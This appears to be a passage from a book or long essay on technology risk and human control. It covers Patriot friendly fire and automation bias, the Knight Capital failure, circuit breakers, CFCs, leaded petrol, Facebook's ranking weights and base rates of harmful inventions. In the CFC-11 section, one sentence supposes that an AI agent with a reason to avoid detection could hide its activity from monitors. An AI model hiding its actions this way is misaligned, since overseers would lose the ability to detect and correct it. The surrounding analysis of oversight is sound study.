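The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence department, judged Patriot's missile defence in the war a substantial success overall. Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. Eight of those engagements succeeded, and the ninth probably did. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties over the same 30 days, so two mistaken shootings amount to roughly one for every 20,000.

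But Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counts 11 engagements by American Patriot units, two of which (18 per cent) hit friendly aircraft. Both figures are right, because when friendly aircraft outnumber enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, even a tiny error rate per flight can account for a large share of the shots. A crew facing an alarm needs to know how often such alarms are right. All nine genuine targets were ballistic missiles, so the only target the American crews shot down as an anti-radiation missile was the Tornado.

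The Board criticised the largely automatic procedure, which was designed for heavy missile attacks, and the training that taught operators to trust the software. It recommended giving operators more control. It also found that the identification system had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports that an Army briefing had already recommended manual operation. But people without such a system made similar mistakes. In a third incident, the pilot of an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one.

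The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force (*Hands on the Trigger*, 2026). The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute. The proposal would also exempt time-critical defensive systems, which would probably include Patriot. A US Army War College Press monograph (2026) offers a more promising approach, in which policy would define human judgement throughout an engagement instead of concentrating on what an operator can do after activating the weapon. In the Tornado case, people had set the broad criteria, trained the crew and sent the battery out without its communications equipment long before the final minute began.

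### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its performance warrants. Psychologists distinguish errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the machine did not alert them to it, from errors of commission, in which they follow the machine's bad recommendations despite evidence against them.

In an experiment published in 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested whether people with a computer aid would miss events it failed to report and follow its advice when it was wrong. They had 80 students perform a simple simulated flying task that included watching gauges and responding to certain readings. Half had an aid that signalled when to respond, and half had only the gauges. The researchers told the first group that the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and that the gauges were always right. When the aid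 failed to report an event, its users responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without the aid. When the aid gave wrong advice, its users followed it about 65 per cent of the time, although the gauges contradicted it.

Students in a simple simulation may not behave like trained crews, but experience does not seem to remove the problem. In a simulator study of airline pilots published in 1998, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues gave a false automated warning of an engine fire. All the pilots who received it shut the engine down, although other instruments showed no fire. In a later experiment, students made fewer errors when the researchers held them accountable for their accuracy or overall performance, so circumstances do affect the bias.

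People usually come to trust a machine through experience. Someone who has checked a good system a thousand times and found nothing wrong has reason to check less carefully, and then misses the fault on the next check. Staying alert is also hard. When Major General Michael Vane asked for help after the Patriot accidents, he described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley concluded that people are very poor at this kind of supervision, and that a badly trained crew in effect leaves an automated system in control.

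In the off-switch game, a machine gains by deferring to a person who may know better. The switch adds little safety if that person is deferring to the machine. The Army has since taught Patriot crews to question the computer's classifications, but Hawley reported in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in tests, especially when events didn't follow the script.

### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was an American stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, its computers bought and sold shares by mistake for about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the fault to Power Peg, a feature Knight had stopped using in 2003. Knight agreed to the order without admitting or denying its findings.

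Knight's order router split each customer order into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. Power Peg, an old feature of the router, had once done this too, and a counter stopped it when it had bought or sold enough shares. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software without testing whether Power Peg still worked. The feature stayed on the servers, where a particular setting could still activate it.

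In July 2012 Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the setting that had activated it. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight servers but missed the eighth, and nobody checked. When trading began on 1 August, customers' orders with that setting activated the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth. Power Peg no longer had its counter, so it kept sending orders for shares that Knight had already bought or sold. It turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades, nearly 1,500 a second, involving 397 million shares.

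From 8:01 that morning, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 automatic emails that named the router and reported the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Someone who did might have had almost an hour and a half to find the fault before the market opened at 9:30 and the losses began.

Once the market opened, senior employees at Knight saw large holdings building up in an account that temporarily held unmatched trades. The account mixed holdings from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where these came from. The monitoring program gave no automatic alarm, did not display the account's limit, and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its engineers looked for the cause while the router kept trading.

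In one attempt to fix the fault, the engineers made it worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. The rate of harm is fixed in the damage relation, but a hurried repair can raise it.

Knight could have prevented most of the loss by disconnecting the router at any time, but its staff lacked the necessary information and a clear rule authorizing them to do so. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account, but nothing stopped the router when the account exceeded it. By the time the firm stopped the orders, it had built up positions worth about $6.65 billion. At the average rate those positions grew, an automatic cut-off at $2 million would have triggered in less than a second.

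The year before, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when it mistakenly used test data in live trading. The SEC found that the firm had acted to prevent that particular error without considering whether other systems might send bad orders. Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges over the larger failure (SEC, 2013).

### Machines that stop themselves

An automatic stop can remove most of the human delay. During the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, a selling program sold about 35,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, in 13 minutes. According to the official report, quoted in Mother Jones (2010), the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers then automatically paused trading in the contract for five seconds at 2:45:28 p.m. to prevent further falls, and prices stabilised when trading resumed.

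FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the selling program kept selling until 2:51, while the market was rising. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, explains that the pause worked by giving other traders time to enter, change or cancel orders. The company had an interest in praising its own safeguard, but the official account also places the recovery immediately after the pause.

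After the five-second pause, the gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal, but FIA, a futures industry association, reports that far fewer orders were still waiting in the market than before. A separate crisis in individual shares had begun at about the same time, and some traded for a penny. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, official advisers thought the pause had worked well but might be too short if important news was moving the market.

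Regulators responded by extending automatic halts, often called circuit breakers. From June 2010, exchanges paused trading in certain shares for five minutes if the price moved 10 per cent within five minutes. They later replaced this rule with moving price limits. Market-wide halts also became easier to trigger, and four stopped trading for 15 minutes each during the falls of March 2020. The halts gave traders time to think, though researchers disagree about whether an approaching halt makes some people sell sooner.

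A breaker helps only if it measures the right thing. Pauses for single shares existed when Knight's router failed, but they responded to sharp price movements rather than to one firm's orders. Knight's mistaken trades were spread across 154 stocks, most of which moved by less than 10 per cent. Nearly 1,300 halts on 24 August 2015 also made it harder for traders to price funds that held halted shares.

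Lifts and railways have older, simpler safeguards. In a modern lift, a spring clamps the brake shut unless an electric current holds it open, so a power cut stops the car. An interlock prevents a dangerous action from starting. The lift motor gets no current until the doors have closed, and the levers in a traditional railway signal box block one another mechanically, so the signaller cannot give two trains clear signals for conflicting routes.

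Railway brakes show how much the choice of default matters. George Westinghouse's first air brake, from 1869, applied the brakes with air pressure from the locomotive. If the hose burst or the train came apart, the rear carriages lost their brakes. His improved version of the early 1870s gave each carriage its own supply of compressed air and applied the brakes whenever pressure in the connecting pipe fell, so the same accident would stop the train. In 1889 a crew near Armagh, in Ireland, divided a train that had stalled on a hill. Its brakes did not come on automatically, and the rear carriages rolled back into another train, killing about 80 people. Parliament made automatic brakes compulsory on passenger trains that year.

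These devices work without anyone having to notice a problem or trust a computer's judgement. They respond to something easy to measure, such as air pressure or whether a door has closed. Stopping the machine is usually harmless and a false alarm causes only a short delay, so engineers can make the devices very sensitive. The same approach would have suited Tang's torpedo, since a device that shut it down after it had turned too far would at worst have wasted the torpedo.

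Patriot has no equally safe default. If it fires at a friendly aircraft, it may kill the crew, and if it holds fire against a real missile, the people it is protecting may die. After the second shooting, the Air Force allowed Patriot units to fire only with its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for this to be practical. Patriot units did not fire again during the war, and luckily no more ballistic missiles came.

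## Products whose harm went unmeasured

Automatic brakes and trading halts protect people only from dangers that somebody has thought to measure. Some products do what their makers asked and pass their tests, but still harm the society that buys them in ways nobody is measuring. A faster operator or a better off-switch would not help, because for years there seems to be no reason to turn the product off.

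Growth makes such harm harder to catch early. Suppose sales of a chemical double every seven years and all of it stays in the air. Then about half of all the chemical ever sold was sold in the last seven years, and 46 years ago the air held about 1 per cent as much as it does now. If the damage is only just visible today, a scientist looking for it at that time would have had to detect an effect a hundred times smaller. By the time anyone can see the damage, many more factories and customers depend on the product.

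### Merton and Collingridge

In a 1936 article, the sociologist Robert Merton gave five reasons why deliberate actions have consequences that nobody anticipated. People may lack the knowledge to foresee a result. They may make a mistake, often by assuming that what worked before will work again, as Australian entomologists did when the moth's success encouraged them to import the toad. Sometimes they want the immediate result so much that they do not consider any others, which Merton called the "imperious immediacy of interest". Their values may require an action regardless of its consequences. Finally, a public prediction may change people's behaviour in a way that stops the prediction from coming true.

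David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that while a technology is new, people can still control it but do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they do, "control has become costly and slow", as Genus and Stirling quote him in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. More laboratory testing can only partly solve this. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that many effects become evident only after people have deployed a technology widely and built other things around it.

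Collingridge concluded that people should prefer technologies they can easily correct. He advised keeping several options open, making systems that tolerate mistakes, and favouring many small units over a few large ones that need expensive, specialised infrastructure. Genus and Stirling complain that scholars constantly cite his dilemma but rarely engage with the rest of his argument.

Any manufacturer can also use the dilemma as an excuse by claiming that nobody could have known its product would cause harm. Two products from the same laboratory show when that claim is true.

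### The refrigerant that passed its tests

Refrigerators in the 1920s commonly used sulphur dioxide, ammonia or methyl chloride, and leaks killed people in their homes. General Motors, which owned the refrigerator maker Frigidaire, gave the problem to Thomas Midgley, an engineer who had taught himself chemistry. His boss, Charles Kettering, says in a radio talk that the new gas had to be nonflammable, nonpoisonous, nonirritating and inexpensive (Kettering, in *Twice in a Lifetime*), but no known substance met all four requirements.

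Midgley used the periodic table to narrow his search to fluorine, an unpromising element for a refrigerant, according to Kettering's memoir *Thomas Midgley*. He and the chemist Albert Henne made a series of compounds and tested each one's boiling point, flammability and toxicity. They chose dichlorodifluoromethane, the first commercially important chlorofluorocarbon (CFC), which the company sold as Freon 12. At a scientific meeting in 1930, Midgley inhaled some and blew out a candle with it.

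Independent tests supported him. Underwriters' Laboratories, an American safety-testing organisation, exposed guinea pigs to various refrigerants. Sulphur dioxide killed or seriously injured them within about five minutes at concentrations of 0.5 to 1 per cent, while Freon 12 caused no apparent injury at about 20 per cent over two hours. Freon also brought large benefits. Before its introduction, only wealthy homeowners and a few large public buildings had air conditioning, according to Invention & Technology's *Thomas Midgley And The Law Of Unintended Consequences*.

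The stability that made CFCs safe in a kitchen made them dangerous elsewhere. Almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, so they circulate for decades and eventually reach the stratosphere. There, ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms, which destroy ozone, the gas that shields life from much of that light:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second reaction releases the chlorine atom unchanged, so a single atom can repeat the cycle and destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Over Antarctica, a related cycle causes most of the ozone loss, helped by clouds that form in extreme cold.

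In 1973 the British scientist James Lovelock and his colleagues reported finding a CFC throughout the air over the Atlantic and said it posed no conceivable hazard. A year later, 44 years after Midgley's candle demonstration, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, proposed that CFCs were destroying ozone.

The United States banned most CFC aerosol sprays in 1978, but the evidence that settled the political debate came in 1985, when British scientists reported that the ozone layer over Antarctica thinned severely each spring. NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* (2026) gives each year's lowest reading in Dobson units, the standard measure of ozone. The lowest reading fell from 194 in 1979 to 124 in 1985, and reached 73 in 1994. NASA's satellite had already detected the thinning, but its software flagged very low readings as possible errors,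 and researchers were still checking them when the British scientists announced their findings.

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. It first required them only to halve CFC production, but later amendments ended nearly all production by 1996 in rich countries and by 2010 in the rest.

The harm continued after production ended because a molecule of Freon 12 lasts about 100 years on average. The share still in the air t years after releases stop is roughly e^(−t/100), or 61 per cent after 50 years. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025) cites a 2022 international assessment that expected ozone to return to 1980 levels by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. NASA now expects the Antarctic recovery in the 2070s, nearly a century and a half after the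 candle demonstration.

Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes a study which found that emissions of chemicals the treaty exempts as factory raw materials could delay the ozone layer's recovery over the middle latitudes by about seven years. The 2026 ozone hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, which NOAA (2026), the American atmospheric agency, attributes to unusual weather. The hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-destroying chemicals were still at their 2000 levels.

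Midgley could not reasonably have foreseen any of this. The first good theory of how ozone forms in the upper atmosphere appeared in 1930, the year of his demonstration, and did not involve chlorine. Manufacturers had the same excuse only until 1974. DuPont, the largest producer, spent much of the next decade arguing that the science was too uncertain to justify tighter limits, and did not promise to stop making CFCs until 1988.

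### Leaded petrol and the 1925 conference

Midgley's earlier invention, leaded petrol, was controversial before it went on sale. In December 1921 he discovered that adding a little tetraethyl lead to petrol prevented knock, in which part of the fuel explodes at the wrong moment, wasting power and damaging the engine. General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey formed a company to sell the additive, and the company called it "Ethyl", so the word "lead" did not appear on the pump.

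Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. In October 1922, William Mansfield Clark, a chemist at the US Public Health Service, warned his superiors that lead dust from exhausts could endanger people on busy streets. When the Surgeon General raised the matter with the companies, Midgley replied that they had considered it seriously, "although no actual experimental data has been taken". He expected the amount of lead on an average street to be too small to detect. Weeks later he took a long break from work to recover from lead poisoning.

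In October 1924, workers making tetraethyl lead at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey began to hallucinate, and five died. Midgley called a press conference, poured the additive over his hands, breathed its vapour for a minute and told reporters he could do this every day without harm. Like the candle trick six years later, the demonstration could at most show that a brief exposure did not visibly hurt him immediately, which people who feared lead dust in the streets had not disputed.

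Several cities and states banned leaded gasoline, and the Ethyl company suspended sales. Surgeon General Hugh Cumming held a conference in Washington on 20 May 1925. Kettering defended the fuel, and Ethyl's Frank Howard called the additive an "apparent gift of God" that would save oil. Grace Burnham of the Workers' Health Bureau replied that it was no gift to the 11 workers it had killed or the 149 it had injured.

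The companies responded to the factory deaths by saying that better equipment and training would protect the workers. This turned out to be largely right, but it did not address the exhaust. Alice Hamilton of Harvard, the country's leading expert on industrial poisons, said that a manufacturer might control conditions inside a factory, "but how are you going to control the whole country?" That spring, 55 years before Collingridge described his dilemma, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson had predicted that the poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed.

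Robert Kehoe, a toxicologist who advised the makers of leaded gasoline, said they would give up the lead additive if anyone could show that it was an actual danger to the public, but that they should not abandon a useful product because of what might happen. A committee of seven experts then examined 252 men, including drivers and garage workers, over about seven months. In January 1926 it reported "no good grounds" for prohibiting the fuel if the companies followed proper safety rules. It also warned that longer or heavier use might produce diseases its short study had missed, and urged the government to keep investigating. Sales resumed, and for about four decades most of the research on the question came from Kehoe's laboratory, which the industry funded.

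The United States began phasing out leaded petrol in the 1970s, partly because lead ruins catalytic converters, the devices that clean a car's exhaust. As sales fell between 1976 and 1980, the average lead level in Americans' blood dropped by 37 per cent. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

Michael McFarland and colleagues estimated in 2022 that Americans alive in 2015 had lost 824 million IQ points, or about 2.6 each, because of childhood exposure to lead from petrol. The figure combines blood measurements with studies linking lead to test scores, so it is much less certain than the fall in blood lead. The United Nations has often cited an estimate that ending leaded petrol prevents over 1.2 million premature deaths a year, but that estimate rests on even broader assumptions.

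A loss of 2.6 IQ points is too small for a parent or doctor to notice in one child, but it matters across a population. IQ scores have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so about 2.3 per cent of people score below 70. If everyone lost 2.6 points, that share would rise by nearly half, to about 3.4 per cent. An examination of 252 adults for signs of poisoning could not have detected such a loss.

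### What the designers could not know and what they discounted

The New York Times' *The Brilliant Inventor Who Made Two of History's Biggest Mistakes* raises the question of how people should introduce new things whose long-term consequences are unknowable. That question fits the refrigerant, but much of the danger of leaded petrol was knowable, and people had pointed it out.

The companies knew that lead was a poison that builds up in the body and that millions of people would breathe it, though they did not know how much would reach people's blood or what a small dose would do to a child's brain. They also had an alternative in alcohol, which prevents knock too and which Midgley had promoted before he found the lead compound. But alcohol would have been harder to patent and profit from, and much more of it was needed to prevent knock. Merton's first cause, ignorance, explains the ozone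 hole well, but his "imperious immediacy of interest" is a better explanation of leaded petrol.

Collingridge's dilemma therefore fits one of the two products better than the other. In 1925 the government could still have stopped leaded petrol easily, because drivers had managed without it three years earlier and sales were already suspended. The dispute was about how much evidence would justify stopping it. Under Kehoe's rule, a product stays on the market until somebody proves it harmful. Critics such as Henderson wanted to keep a known poison out of general use until independent research showed it was safe.

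The stricter rule would have kept lead out of petrol, but it would not have protected the ozone layer, because in 1930 critics had no reason to suspect CFCs and no available test would have given them one. Delaying every invention that alarmed somebody would also have meant losing many that proved harmless. But lead was a familiar substance, and there were real grounds for concern about it. The companies could have measured the dust in a few busy streets before the first sale, but they chose to sell leaded petrol and find out about its effects that way.

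### Facebook's ranking change

Software can also cause unmeasured harm by optimising a measure that only roughly matches what its designers want. In January 2018 Facebook announced a change to how it ranked posts in users' feeds. Its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that he wanted people to have more "meaningful social interactions" with friends and family instead of passively watching videos. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook, but thought that time would be more valuable.

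A computer cannot measure whether an interaction is meaningful, so engineers chose things it could count and gave each a weight. The Wall Street Journal published the weights in September 2021, from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, had copied. A like was worth 1 point, a reaction emoji or a reshare without text was worth 5, and a substantial comment was worth 30. The system also adjusted the points for how close the people involved were.

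Suppose the system expects a friend's holiday photo to get a like from 30 per cent of viewers and a long comment from 1 per cent. Ignoring the other adjustments, its score is

0.30 × 1 + 0.01 × 30 = 0.60

An insulting political post might get a like from only 5 per cent, an angry emoji from another 5 per cent and a long comment from 3 per cent. Its score is

0.05 × 1 + 0.05 × 5 + 0.03 × 30 = 1.20

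The insult scores twice as high as the photo, even though far fewer people like it. Before adjusting for closeness, the formula gives 30 points to each comment, whether it is part of an argument between strangers or a chat between old friends. The adjustments would have to be large to put the photo ahead.

Facebook's own researchers wrote in internal memos that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares". Political parties in Europe told the company that they had changed what they posted. One in Poland said that its posts had gone from about half negative to 80 per cent negative because of the new ranking. In 2020, staff proposed removing some of the extra weight given to posts likely to spread through long chains of reshares. Staff made the change for civic and health topics, but according to an internal note, Zuckerberg was unwilling to extend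 it widely if it materially reduced Facebook's count of meaningful social interactions.

Facebook replied that any ranking system can promote some objectionable content, and that it had a team working on this. A spokeswoman also denied that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions, noting that partisan divisions in the United States had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. She was right about the trend, but the researchers had made a narrower claim, that the formula rewarded angry and misleading posts. The Washington Post reported from the same documents that Facebook had cut the weight of the angry emoji to zero in September 2020. After the change, users saw less misinformation and disturbing content, and were as active as before.

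#### Experiments on the feed

The best evidence suggests that the ranking had little effect on what people believed over a few months. Academics working with Meta, Facebook's parent company, ran several experiments on consenting users around the 2020 US election and published the first results in 2023. In one three-month experiment with more than 23,000 Facebook users, Andrew Guess and colleagues gave some users a feed that showed the newest posts first and left the others with the usual ranked feed. Those with the newest-first feed spent much less time on Facebook. They saw less uncivil content, but more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. Their political attitudes and hostility to the other party did not change measurably.

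In a second experiment, the researchers removed reshared posts from some users' feeds. Those users saw less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and knew less about current events as a result, but the change again had no detectable effect on their opinions. In a third experiment, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues cut content from politically like-minded sources by about a third, and attitudes still did not change.

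These large, careful experiments count against the popular belief that Facebook's algorithm was radicalising the average user, but they do not show that the 2018 change was harmless. Each one altered the feeds of only a small share of users, so a Polish party had no reason to write kinder posts. If the ranking mainly affected what parties and publishers produced, both groups in each experiment were exposed to that effect. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues also pointed out in 2024 that Facebook had introduced emergency measures against misinformation during the study, so the control group's feed was less harmful than normal.

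A later experiment on X, formerly Twitter, did find an effect. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of about 1,200 users for ten days. Showing people fewer posts hostile to political opponents warmed their feelings towards the other party by about 2 points on a 100-point scale, and showing them more had the opposite effect. The change was small, and nobody knows how long it lasts.

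### Side effects without an agent

Leaded petrol is a good counterexample to the claim that harm comes only from users. Drivers used it exactly as the company intended, and families used their refrigerators as intended too. So a designer's promise that a product will stay under human control is not a reason to think it is safe.

But none of these products chose its own steps towards a goal. Facebook's ranking system comes closest, since it learned from users' behaviour which posts would attract comments, much as YouTube's recommender learned which videos would lead to more viewing. Yet the resistance to changing its weights came from managers who cared about the measure. When engineers set the value of the angry emoji to zero, the system ranked posts by the new formula.

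The most serious known violation of the ozone treaty involved CFC-11, a banned gas used mainly to make insulating foam. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that CFC-11 emissions had been rising since about 2012. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, where investigators had found factories using the gas illegally, and emissions fell after the authorities acted. The factory owners had tried to hide their use of the gas, but it still drifted to monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan, whereas an AI agent with a reason to avoid detection could hide its own activity.

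## How often the expectation has held

Most inventions do roughly what their makers expect, so few people write about them. Cane toads, leaded petrol and the Morris worm are famous because they went wrong. Such cases show that the tool assumption can fail, but we also need the number of attempts to work out how often it does. Fifty disasters would be a failure rate of 10% if there had been 500 inventions, but only 0.001% if there had been 5 million.

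The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) collects many such cases, including mercury poisoning in Japan and the insecticide DDT. In most of them, people had ignored early warnings. The cases are useful for learning how companies and regulators go wrong, but not for estimating how often they do, because the agency chose its topics on the advice of its editors and an advisory board rather than by sampling.

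There is also no agreed total number of inventions. The United States alone has granted more than 12 million patents, though most cover small improvements and many never lead to a product. Dividing by that figure would make almost any list of disasters look negligible. Counting only major technologies, such as electricity, cars and nuclear power, reduces the total to a few dozen, nearly all of which have killed people.

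Successes are also hard to count. A survey in 1970 would still have listed the refrigerant Freon 12 as a success after 40 years, because no one yet knew that it damaged the ozone layer. And makers drop many dangerous ideas before anyone outside the company hears of them, so products on sale are safer than inventions in general.

### Organisms released against pests

Biological control, the use of living organisms against pests, is one of the few fields in which researchers have counted how often the expectation held. In *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?* (2014), Suckling and Sforza counted 512 kinds of organism that people had released against weeds by May 2012. They found records of 43 that also attacked other plants. Four of those, or 0.8 per cent of all 512, reduced the other plants' numbers.

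The four were the moth that had cleared Australia's prickly pear and three weevils that attack native thistles in North America. Only two of them did harm in places where people had deliberately introduced them. All four attacked close relatives of their target weeds, and Suckling and Sforza consider the harm predictable. Before releasing one of the weevils in 1969, scientists had checked that it was safe for crops, but few people then cared much about native thistles.

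The true rate is probably somewhat higher. Few programmes went back to look for damage, although Suckling and Sforza think someone would usually have noticed a plant in decline. Many organisms also died out soon after release, before they could do harm. In New Zealand, about 36 per cent failed to establish. If the same were true everywhere, the four serious cases would make up 1.2 per cent of the roughly 330 organisms that survived. If observers had also missed half of the serious cases, the rate would be 2.4 per cent.

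For organisms released against insects and other animal pests, van Lenteren and Bueno (2026), in *Benefits and Risks of Native and Exotic Biological Control Agents*, made a comparable count in Latin America and the Caribbean:

| Foreign species introduced | Number | Reported as harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Parasitoids (insects whose young grow in or on another insect and kill it) | 338 | 0 |
| Predatory insects and other invertebrates | 114 | 1 |
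| Predatory vertebrates | 2 | 2 |

The harmful insect was the harlequin ladybird, which eats many kinds of prey besides aphids. Native ladybirds reportedly declined in four countries after it arrived. The vertebrates were the cane toad and the Indian mongoose. People brought the mongoose to Jamaica in 1872 to kill rats in the sugar cane. It killed rats, but it also ate reptiles and ground-nesting birds and carried rabies.

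These figures come from published accounts, not new surveys, and until about 50 years ago people who released such species rarely checked for harm. *Using the egg parasitoid Anastatus bifasciatus* also cites an earlier review by Lynch and colleagues, who found more harm to other species' populations from repeated mass releases than from introductions meant to be permanent. Some of this harm was local and brief.

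Van Lenteren and Bueno also checked an international database, which listed 387 foreign species for the region and no reported harm from any of them. But the database covers only permanent introductions, so it omitted the one harmful insect, the ladybird, which people had released in large numbers for immediate control.

On this evidence, specialists who choose their organisms carefully seldom do serious harm. As with the cactus moth in Australia, the organisms were safe mainly because they had narrow diets, not because anyone could recall them.

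### The study of false alarms

People would have some reason to discount a new product warning if most earlier ones had proved baseless. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the European agency's report, Hansen and Tickner examined 88 cases that other writers had cited as needless regulation and accepted only four as false alarms. A case counted only if a regulator had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence showed with "high confidence", at least 67 per cent on their scale, that the risk did not exist.

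One of the four began in January 1976, when twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with a new strain of flu similar to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic. One of them died. The US government set out to vaccinate the whole population and vaccinated about 40 million people, but stopped after some of them developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. The expected epidemic never came. The other three were warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, regulators' long reluctance to approve irradiated food, and extra planting of maize in 1971 against a crop disease that did much less damage than expected.

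The full list of verdicts breaks down like this:

| Verdict on the alleged false alarm | Cases |
|---|---|
| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 |
| The risk was real | 28 |
| Regulators never acted | 11 |
| Critics looked at only part of the risk | 7 |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 |
| It was a false alarm | 4 |

Four in 88 is therefore not the share of fears that prove false. The 11 cases without regulation include the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. Large studies found no such link, but Hansen and Tickner did not count the claim as a false alarm because no regulator had restricted the vaccine. An opinion piece published by Cambridge Network, a British business network, objected to this part of the definition. The 32 unsettled cases matter even more, because if all of them proved harmless, false alarms would rise from 5 to 41 per cent of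 the list.

The verdicts go back to a journal article, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). Cox (2007) replied in *Regulatory False Positives* that Hansen and colleagues had labelled many uncertain risks "real" when nobody had demonstrated any harm. For example, he said, they had treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values. Such criteria could make even a nonexistent risk count as real, which might explain why they found so few false alarms.

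Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that such judgements are partly subjective, and they published their criteria so that others could repeat the work. Their strongest result is about the critics of regulation, whose own examples included acid rain, the ozone layer and the link between second-hand smoke and lung cancer. But the critics compiled their list to make a point, so, like a list of disasters, it isn't a random sample and can't show how often warnings come true.

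### Asilomar

In 1974 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different organisms. Berg had planned to put DNA from an animal tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other scientists worried that such bacteria might escape, multiply in people and spread cancer.

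About 140 people, most of them scientists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for experiments they judged more dangerous. For some experiments, they wanted researchers to use bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. They put off the most dangerous experiments. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these ideas into rules for the research it funded.

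The feared epidemic never happened. Laboratories have since done vast numbers of such experiments, and drug companies use modified bacteria to make insulin. Berg wrote in 2008 that, as far as anyone knew, none of the work had endangered public health.

The NIH began to loosen its rules on recombinant DNA within a few years, and the number of experiments grew enormously, but no known epidemic followed. If the precautions had been holding back a serious danger, we would expect accidents to have become more common as they were relaxed. NIH researchers also tested the danger directly, and reported in 1979 that mice given live, weakened *E. coli* containing the DNA of a mouse tumour virus did not become infected.

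Harmlessness therefore explains most of the outcome, at least for ordinary experiments. The record is much weaker evidence about work with dangerous germs, because that work stayed under strict containment. The scientists at Asilomar were right to be unsure, because nobody had done the mouse experiment yet. Their caution delayed some research, but it gave them time to find out whether the danger was real.

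### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that a nuclear explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Each fusion would release energy that could cause more fusions, and the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. His colleague Hans Bethe quickly dismissed the idea, but Teller and Emil Konopinski later examined it in detail.

Their calculation compares two rates. Very hot air gains energy when its nuclei fuse, and it loses energy when its electrons give off radiation, which escapes. The reaction can spread only if

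energy gained per second > energy lost per second

Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists assumed that two nuclei would react whenever they came close enough to touch. They assumed the more dangerous case wherever they were unsure. Even so, energy losses exceeded gains at every temperature. The margin was narrowest at a little over 100 billion degrees, where losses were still about 1.6 times the gains. That temperature is roughly a thousand times hotter than the inside of a fission bomb.

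They also calculated that the reaction would need a heated ball of air about 57 metres in radius, since too much of the energy would escape from a smaller one. Heating that much air to 100 billion degrees would take the complete fission of more than 1,000 tonnes of bomb material. The bomb in the first nuclear test, in July 1945, contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium.

According to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, physicists knew before the test that ignition was impossible, and Enrico Fermi was joking when he took bets on whether the test would destroy all life on Earth. Teller and Konopinski were a little more guarded when they wrote up the work with a colleague in 1946. They thought it unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but recommended further study because the argument was complicated and lacked good experimental support.

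The air did not catch fire because the test could not ignite it, and that would have been true even if nobody had done the calculation. Their caution gave the physicists a reason to believe this before the test. The strength of that reason depends on how often such calculations are wrong. In 1954 American physicists expected Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific, to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute little. The fallout poisoned islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

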